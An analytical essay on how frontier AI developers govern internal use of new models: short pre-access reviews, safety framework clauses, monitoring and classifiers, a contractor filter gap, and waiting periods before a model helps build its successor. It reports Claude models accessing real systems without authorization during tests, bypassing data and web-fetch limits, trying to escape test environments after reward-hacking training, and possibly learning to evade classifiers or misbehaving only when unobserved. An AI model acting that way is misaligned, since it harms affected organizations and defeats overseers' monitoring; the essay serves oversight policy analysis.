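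Anthropic's August Risk Report makes a related distinction between pervasive misalignment, which affects a broad range of situations, and misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic is more confident that its models lack severe pervasive misalignment than that they lack a severe context-dependent form. thezvi objects that this offers little comfort, since a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. The objection seems right for a short review in particular. The *Alignment Risk Update* also describes the extreme case of a model that acts only in ways that will stay unnoticed for months, even after public release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, but a 24-hour review could not rule it out.

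Hurried tests can also go wrong. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. thezvi describes a later case in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only in a large retrospective review. A team with a single day is even less likely to notice a misconfigured test environment, so there is good reason to do the practice runs that Anthropic recommended to itself.

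It is hard to show that the February review gave Anthropic false assurance, because without it the company would presumably have followed its earlier practice and opened the model to agents a day sooner. Anthropic's clearer mistake was treating a coarse check as sufficient for widespread use on the first day. The review had tested only a few acute dangers, so its result better supported a limited first deployment, like the one Anthropic later chose for Model 2.

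A written safety case would make it harder to read too much into a passed review. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why it is safe to deploy. For a short review, the report could be a few pages long, as long as it stated which dangers the team had tested, how rare a behavior its samples could have revealed, and which uses the evidence did not cover. Research leadership would then need some other justification for allowing those uses.

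METR puts more emphasis on assessing the company as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that periodic assessments like this are much more promising for such risks than assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed. They can cover permissions and monitoring across many models, and they allow far more time than a pre-access review. But a new model can arrive at any point in the cycle. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff eight days after METR's assessment window began. A company that relied only on periodic assessments would have had no check on the day its agents changed models.

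## Limits and monitoring while the result is pending

A developer that gives staff a new model before finishing its assessment relies mostly on controls it already runs for other models. Framework clauses on interim risk add little at this stage, because they generally apply only once the developer finds that a model needs stronger safeguards. The existing controls can prevent a lot of harm, but only where the developer applies them. The most serious failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved contractors and outside tests, which its usual filters or monitoring did not cover.

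### What the frameworks promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called its stronger protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". The ASL-3 deployment standard called for safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the ASL-3 security standard called for strong protection against theft of model weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic promised that if it determined a model needed ASL-3 safeguards but could not put them in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

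Suppose staff receive a model on day 0, the company determines on day 40 that the model needs the stronger safeguards, and engineers finish installing them on day 60. The clause covers only the last 20 days, not the first 40, when the company knows least about the model.

The clause also applied only to dangers for which Anthropic had decided what safeguards were required. It had not decided this for cyberattacks, so even a firm finding that a model had expert hacking abilities would not have triggered the clause. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a subject for continuing study, with tests either before or after deployment. Anthropic said only that it would consider tiered access or a phased deployment for models with advanced hacking abilities.

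Version 3.0 replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it instead promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. This promise suits the pending period better in one respect, because it does not depend on a finding about the new model. Version 3.0 includes restricting and monitoring internal use to prevent sabotage by AI systems only as a recommendation for the industry.

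OpenAI's closest equivalent is its promise to start work on safeguards once a system seems likely to cross a threshold. The isolation and monitoring that OpenAI described in November 2026 are more useful while a result is pending, because they depend on the stage a model has reached and apply even if no one has made a finding. Google's approval step for high-risk internal use is required only after a finding.

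### The precaution with Claude Opus 4

A developer can apply safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and continued to study whether the model had reached the threshold.

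This cautious default lets evaluators keep testing without leaving the model less protected in the meantime. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to check whether such a model might need the next level of protection, ASL-4. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need it.

The precaution changed less for people inside the company. The deployment standard formally covered employees as well as customers, and those who worked with the model weights faced tighter security. But the safeguards for this threshold were designed to address misuse and theft, not to stop an agent from deleting data or working around a restriction on its own initiative.

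Anthropic also activated the protections together with the public launch, so the precaution does not show how staff should use early snapshots. It did not cover everyone who used Anthropic's models through internal channels, because a gap in the weapons filters for contractors began the same month and lasted almost a year.

### What each measure protects against

Staged access limits how many people and systems a faulty model can affect, reduces the number of insiders who could misuse it, and lets the developer withdraw it quickly. Anthropic started this way with Model 2, as did OpenAI with its long-running model. But the first users are still exposed, and a developer can lose track of who they are. In spring 2026, a few contractors used Mythos Preview even though it was not part of their assigned work.

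Restricted permissions limit the damage an agent can do while in use. For example, an agent may be able to edit one project but not read model weights or connect to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive in which Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. The company also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These limits cannot protect whatever the agent needs for its work. An agent that repairs infrastructure, for instance, needs permission to change it and could use that permission to break it.

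That drive began in early April 2026, about six weeks after staff received Mythos Preview. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its methods of access control and monitoring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It took most teams until early summer to meet the criteria for returning to their usual jobs. Mythos Preview's pending period had ended by 7 April, so staff used the model for nearly all of that period before the drive could have had much effect.

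Reviewing logged activity helps a developer find misconduct that the user did not notice, and patterns that no single user could see. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed safeguards that included automatic monitoring of internal Claude Code use, monitoring of proposed code changes, and informal monitoring by staff as they worked. The Claude Code monitoring was "offline", meaning it examined sessions after the fact. If an agent takes an action every ten seconds and a reviewer sees the log an hour later, the agent has already taken 360 actions. Log review can therefore stop a problem from recurring, but it often cannot prevent the first case.

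OpenAI has published figures for a similar system. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests by staff. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which is meant for dangers such as coherent scheming.

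The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison does not show how many well-hidden problems they and the monitor both missed. Testing the monitor directly can help with that, although such tests may also be narrower than they first appear. Three days after publishing its April report on Mythos Preview's alignment risks, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. METR thought in October that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

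Automatic blocking can stop an action before it takes effect, which matters most when the action can't be undone. By August, Anthropic was using isolated environments or automatic classifiers (programs that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) for the most autonomous forms of internal agent use. But a classifier can block only what it recognizes as unacceptable, and if it blocks too much legitimate work, staff have a reason to want exceptions. During training, the model may also learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the bad behavior, so Anthropic modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion.

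In human code review, a person checks an agent's proposed change before any system runs it. This is especially useful against subtle sabotage, including sabotage of the code that trains or monitors later models, because an automated reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. The volume of agent-written code makes human review hard to staff. Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If an agent submits 200 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewing that one agent's changes would take more than eight people working full time.

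Anthropic uses automated review for changes to its infrastructure code, and its experience vetting training tasks suggests what happens when human reviewers fall behind. In spring 2026, it was producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could vet them, and people had to rule on each one that the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. A developer with too few reviewers would do better to reserve them for changes that could do the most harm, such as those to security controls and monitoring systems.

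### The missing filters on contractors' conversations

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors were responsible for vetting them, and many did not screen them adequately.

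The case involved contractors rather than employees, and not all of the exchanges were with new models. It still matters for the pending period because a developer may need people outside its staff to work with a model before release. Restricting a new model to "internal" users offers little reassurance if they include tens of thousands of people the company has not vetted.

A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs that reviewers would have checked. Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by saying they have several, which is a sound defense only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a filter stops 90 percent of dangerous requests, and log review catches 90 percent of those that get through. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both. If a single mistake disables both for 5 percent of traffic, nearly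 6 percent do (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595). Improving the filter would hardly change that figure, so the developer would have to find the mistake.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations containing information that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

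Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review supports that view but does not prove it. Red-teaming requests look much like real ones, so an automated search cannot easily distinguish them. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the search had flagged, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be harmful, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, even though none of the 30 showed misuse. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

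The company concluded from this that other such gaps had become more likely. Its February Risk Report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low", not "very low" as it originally published.

The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview happened on the same platforms. An outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and the company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a credential that gave them access to models beyond their assignments. They could reach Mythos Preview this way for about two weeks, without the biological filters. Depending on when in April the tip arrived, some of that time may have fallen within the model's pending period. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights or customer data.

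### Incidents in testing and in staff use

The incidents that drew the most attention in summer 2026 happened during tests, not in employees' daily work. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. TechSpot reports that these occurred in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice target. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

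Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which an early version of Opus 4.6 caused in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. So when the company judged Opus 4.6 against its thresholds in February, it did not know that a version of the model had already broken into a real system during testing. An assessment can miss evidence from its own tests if nobody reads the transcripts closely enough.

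Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million, about 2 percent, that a quick scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Most of the sources Anthropic lists for these transcripts are evaluations, red teaming and training, so the result is more reassuring about testing than about staff use. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so they are closer to one mistake with repeated consequences than to four separate failures.

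In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases from both settings. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on access to data, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents. The report groups these cases by type of behavior, so it does not provide a count of incidents in staff use.

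| Setting | What happened | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partner's cybersecurity tests | Four incidents of unauthorized access to real systems | Anthropic notified the affected organizations |
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet, to which testers had deliberately given it access | Anthropic began an in-depth analysis |
| Evaluations and internal use, disclosed together in October | Four types of unwanted action on real websites or servers | Minimal impact, according to Anthropic |
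| Staff use of Mythos Preview | A few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions | Anthropic adjusted the model's training |
| Limited staff use of OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured | OpenAI paused access and added monitoring |

Frequencies from cybersecurity evaluations do not carry over to employees' use of coding agents, or the reverse. Cybersecurity evaluators remove a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do, and they run the same test many thousands of times. As Anthropic points out, such tests also reward persistence and creativity in getting past obstacles. An employee's coding agent normally works on a more harmless task under closer monitoring, but it has real permissions inside the company.

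The underlying faults could appear in a test or in ordinary work. In its preliminary analysis of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found motivated reasoning and recklessness. The models may have interpreted signs of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and the false instructions probably made this motivated reasoning worse. Recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, is harder to blame on the test, and an agent trying to finish ordinary work could show it too.

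### What Anthropic changed

Before July, Anthropic put more effort into monitoring its employees' agents than its evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single safeguard, configuring the test environment correctly. That is a weakness in a safety process, because developers test new models when they do not yet know what the models will do.

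Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and checked recent internal evaluations. It found configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

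Anthropic stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for training. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or a newer classifier. Anthropic also asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to practices including verifying the isolation before every evaluation, stating explicitly what the model may and may not do, and monitoring runs continuously. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

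The main change for staff use was that Anthropic extended its after-the-fact log review to most other forms of internal work with its frontier agents. It was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Without such controls, a researcher's own script could run a new model with far fewer protections than the tools most staff use.

Anthropic suspects that the bad behavior these measures contain comes partly from training tasks that a model can pass by cheating. It had already frozen changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April to repair them, and it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of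 its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. This supports Anthropic's explanation but does not prove that cheating caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was blunt but sensible for a company that had repeatedly misjudged what its models could reach. However, it also means evaluators learn less about how a model behaves on the real web. If the agents staff use do have web access, some of that behavior will first appear during internal deployment, and monitoring there will have to catch it.

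### A frontier model held back from full staff use

By November, Anthropic had also delayed making a new frontier model fully available inside the company. In the meantime, it restricted staff use of the model, kept testing it, and improved its monitoring and controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development enough to manage its risks and lists the delay among the steps the company has taken on its own. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

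The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. In the passage about internal use, Amodei does not name the model or say how long the delay was or how many employees kept access.

The decision to wait differs markedly from Anthropic's decision in February, when it opened Mythos Preview for widespread staff use after a 24-hour review. Waiting shows that a leading developer can restrict internal use before testing ends and still consider itself competitive, which weakens the argument that any such wait is impractical. But Amodei was arguing for new legislation, so he had reason to present the company's restraint favorably. Anthropic's policy also did not require the delay, so the company could still give its next model to all staff on the first day.

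## Waiting periods before a new model helps build its successor

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps to build a better one.

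### What the 14 days cover

The waiting period starts when training ends, according to the wording that Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*. Staff may have the model before then, as when Anthropic's employees used early versions of Claude Mythos Preview while its training continued. Read literally, the wording would let researchers use such a snapshot for capability research before the waiting period starts, then make them stop for two weeks when the finished model arrives. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend this.

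*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong nearly three weeks earlier, had proposed a rule without this gap. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a snapshot's exact weights. Until a set number of days had passed, it could use that snapshot only for safety testing and further training. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could let the developer use one named snapshot early to deal with an emergency.

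Anthropic's rule does not define which models advance the frontier, or whether the comparison is with Anthropic's own best model or the best from any developer. If Anthropic fell behind, its new model could be weaker than a competitor's and still be the strongest tool its researchers had ever used. Anthropic's Model 2 was far ahead of Mythos 5 on problems from the company's own research but only slightly ahead on a general index, so whether it counted could also depend on the measure used.

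Safety and security teams can use the new model from the start, as the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The rule mentions only capability research, so other employees could presumably also use the model for product code or customer support. An agent with an employee's permissions might therefore be running inside the company on the first day. The 14-day wait addresses the danger that a model people have barely studied helps to build the next one, but not the danger that an agent deletes data or that an insider gets the model's help with a cyberattack.

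The wait is separate from Anthropic's safety framework, whose current version dates from July. Amodei introduced the wait "as an experiment" and, according to Parekh, distinguishes such steps from permanent commitments. He may lengthen the wait and hopes to formalize such steps over time. Until then, Anthropic could shorten or drop the wait without amending the framework.

### The proposed legal wait

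Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. His proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

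Amodei's reason is that recursive self-improvement covers a broad range of activities. Some are unremarkable, such as using models to write code that filters training data, which developers have done for years. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. A waiting period sets a limit between these extremes without requiring anyone to decide exactly how much automation is too much.

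*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, notes that Anthropic's own waiting period of 14 days is shorter than the one its chief executive recommends. The story connects the gap to investor pressure to keep releasing models; Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter, but argues that it still prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately and gives people more time to study the model first.

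Suppose a company's researchers receive a better model every 56 days. With a 14-day wait, each model can still spend 42 days helping to build the next. With a 60-day wait, the next model arrives before the current one becomes available for capability research, so no model can contribute to its immediate successor.

| Wait | Share of the 56-day interval | Best model available for capability research during the interval |
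|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25 percent | Second-newest for 14 days, then the newest for 42 |
| 60 days | 107 percent | Third-newest for 4 days, then the second-newest for 52 |
| 90 days | 161 percent | Third-newest for 34 days, then the second-newest for 22 |

A fixed wait also has more effect as development speeds up. If models arrived every four weeks, a 14-day wait would take up half the interval. If each model helped build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 models a year, and a 60-day wait at most 6. The limit of 26 would matter only if new models arrived about every two weeks, so the 14-day wait mainly guards against much faster development than in this example.

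### A clock or a gate

Both of these waiting periods end on a set day, whether or not the developer has finished assessing the model. A rule tied to the assessment would instead keep the model from helping build its successor until the assessment was finished and the result was acceptable.

Under a gate, capability researchers can start using the model once the assessment is finished, if the result allows it. Under a clock, they can start after a fixed number of days. A rule that combined the two would make them wait for whichever came later. The assessment of Mythos Preview took up to 42 days from the first staff access. A 14-day clock that started on the same day would have let researchers use the model to build its successor for up to 28 days before Anthropic made its determination. A 60-day clock would have been long enough for this assessment, but not for one that took more than 60 days.

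Two weeks is also short compared with outside testing periods. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, which is twice Anthropic's wait. METR spent three weeks actively evaluating GPT-5 in 2025.

With a fixed waiting period, outsiders can check compliance using two dates and a record of use, and the developer gains nothing by hurrying its tests. If access depends on a review instead, a developer that controls the review can approve the model after a day, much as Anthropic did when it gave staff Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. If the government controls the review, its decision is likely to be disputed. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment,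 but still wants the government to be able to block internal deployments, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public risk of their own work.

A strict gate would also cut off evidence from researchers' own use of the model, unless it allowed a small pilot. A finding on automated research depends partly on this evidence, which can start to arrive on day 15 under Anthropic's timeline.

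Amodei's proposed law would impose conditions as well as a waiting period. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and the government could block either step. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards to limiting the computing power available for AI research, because blocking gives companies an incentive to make the technology safer. Anthropic's recent delay of one model's full internal deployment was also closer to a conditional block than to a fixed waiting period.

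OpenAI's proposals also resemble gates. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss, which, like the old effective-compute triggers, does not reflect reinforcement learning.

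On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. In Reece's reading, Anthropic worries about how fast AI advances and OpenAI about how much smarter than people it becomes. A company that shares both concerns could address speed with a waiting period and capability with conditions a model must meet before it helps build its successor.

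### How much delay a wait produces

The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days, and the direct delay would be shorter because researchers keep working with the model they already have during each wait.

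How much time researchers lose by waiting depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the older model doubles the pace of research and the new one would triple it. In 14 days with the older model, researchers do what would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 4.7 days. In general, a wait of w days sets them back w × (1 − s₁/s₂) days, where s₁ is the pace with the older model and s₂ the pace with the new one. At the same speeds, a 60-day wait would set them back 20 days.

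*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is already making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Staff keep all of this help during the waiting period because it comes from existing models.

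This is a good reason not to expect much from a 14-day wait today, but it is weaker for a sudden jump in capability, the case Amodei fears most. If research would go ten times as fast with the new model and twice as fast with the older one, the same wait delays research by 11.2 days. The formula also counts only lost research time. However good the older model is, the wait still gives people two weeks to look for faults before the new model helps build its successor.

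Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to highly advanced AI, has tried to estimate the total effect of waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar calculation using the group's model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
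|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The later milestones are delayed by more than one waiting period because the delays add up over several generations of models. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland makes the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The figures for the 14-day wait depend on it staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, so an experiment that Anthropic ends after one model would achieve much less. Lifland still calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and values the practice they give in using this method.

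A stricter rule could restrict the older model directly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss lags, which let researchers use only models that are some months old, and freezes, which bar any model above a set level of capability from AI research. Under a freeze, the best permitted model stops improving. They think a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research is about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the cap with one of the other two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the others have longer-term benefits.

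The wait matters more if a company is also holding models back from the public, as Anthropic was in November. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise a company's researchers can move further ahead with models that outsiders cannot examine. Two weeks without capability research reduces that lead only slightly.

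### Research that serves both purposes

Anthropic's rule depends on what the research is "aimed at", and much AI research has more than one use. To improve alignment, Anthropic repaired training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, but a model that can no longer cheat may also learn the intended skill better. A tool that shows researchers why a model failed could help them make it safer or more capable. A team could therefore let the new model repair tasks or build such a tool during the 14 days and describe it as safety work.

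Allowing safety work during the waiting period also has a risk, because the model that people understand least could end up working on the monitoring and evaluations meant to catch its faults. If the model sabotaged that work, the damage might continue after the waiting period ends.

The proposal from annawang largely avoids the classification problem by barring every internal use except safety testing. But security teams then cannot use the new model to find holes in the company's own systems, which Anthropic's models have done at scale, and staff cannot learn about the model's faults from ordinary work until the wait is over. A narrower rule would keep the exemption but require teams to register each safety project before using the new model on it, and would keep the model away from training data, training code and reinforcement learning tasks for the full period. Borderline cases would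 remain, but teams would have to argue for them in advance. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has given employee-like access could check the register against the logs.

### If rivals do not wait

No other major developer appears to have adopted a matching wait by early December 2026. According to Parekh, within hours of Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that the industry should slow down, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. A company gives up much less by agreeing in general than by keeping its best model from its own researchers.

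Amodei expects good practices to spread through what Anthropic calls a Race to the Top. Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws competitors into that race too. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's standard is "still woefully inadequate", so it would not be enough for others to match it.

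Competition is a weak reason to refuse a 14-day wait. By Amodei's account, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing about five days per model would seldom change their order. A 60-to-90-day wait could change it, which is why Amodei wants the law to require that wait of every American company near the frontier. The law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of that lead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

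## What must be reported about models in internal use, and when

The waiting period Amodei wants is not yet law. Existing rules on models in internal use mostly require the developer to report on them, and the report can come weeks or months after staff start using the model.

### When Anthropic has to report on an internal model

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model that was publicly deployed on that date. It must also cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier Risk Report. A model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully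 autonomous research always qualifies.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks of these kinds significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analyzed. If staff first use a model on day 0 and Anthropic makes this determination on day 50, the analysis is due by day 80. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination, and if Anthropic decides that the model adds no significant risk, it does not have to publish a separate analysis.

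These rules differ from the ones that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date that a report describes | Day of publication | Up to 30 days before publication |
| Internal models that a report must cover | Those that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models | Those that it determines could pose misalignment or automated research risks significantly beyond those of models in an earlier Risk Report |
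| Update on an internal model between reports | Within 30 days of determining that a report would have to cover it | Within 30 days of determining that its misalignment or automated research risks significantly exceed those of every model publicly analyzed |

According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.3 refined the approach to updates in May, and version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic wanted its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards, and did not want to add very recent events at short notice. That is reasonable for a 186-page document. But a model that staff first use the day after the coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, because the current report can take another 30 days to come out and the next one another six months. Anthropic could report the model sooner only through the separate analysis.

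Under the new comparison, Anthropic does not have to write repeatedly about a series of similar internal models. Small improvements can still add up to a reporting duty, because each new model is compared only with models that Anthropic has publicly analyzed. However, fewer types of risk now count. Version 3.0 counted the risks from any of the policy's thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, an internal model that was much better than its predecessors at helping to design a biological weapon, but no more dangerous in other ways, would not need to appear in a report until its release.

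### Whether the first report should have covered Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, Version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, and its staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview. The report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In April, the Mythos Preview system card revealed the date of internal access, and readers on the forum LessWrong then asked whether the February report should have covered the new model too.

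They argued that Mythos Preview clearly posed greater risks than Opus 4.6, and that the policy required a report to cover any such model in internal use. Anthropic also had some idea of the model's abilities by then, since early results had prompted the 24-hour review.

The policy's wording favors Anthropic. It required a report to cover an internal model "when we determine" that the model could pose significant additional risks, and Anthropic could expect a model to be very capable without having determined this. The order of events within the day is also unknown, so the report may have come out before any employee had access. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had timed the two events to keep the model out of the report. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic could have done that by giving employees access a day later.

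Anthropic does not appear to have answered the question publicly. The omission probably complied with the policy as written, but it defeated much of the policy's purpose. Anyone who read the report the day it came out learned that Anthropic considered the risks from its models very low or low, but not that a much more capable model was about to be widely used inside the company. The policy allowed Anthropic to include additional models voluntarily, and it could have told readers in a single paragraph that the assessment was about to become outdated.

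Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks, its most striking ability, would not have settled whether the report had to cover the model. Version 3.0 counted only risks connected with its own thresholds, and cyberattacks were not among them. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber risks out of the main threats in its Risk Reports. To show that the report had to cover Mythos Preview, a critic would therefore have to rely on the danger of sabotage, weapons or automated research, and Anthropic was still gathering evidence on all of these.

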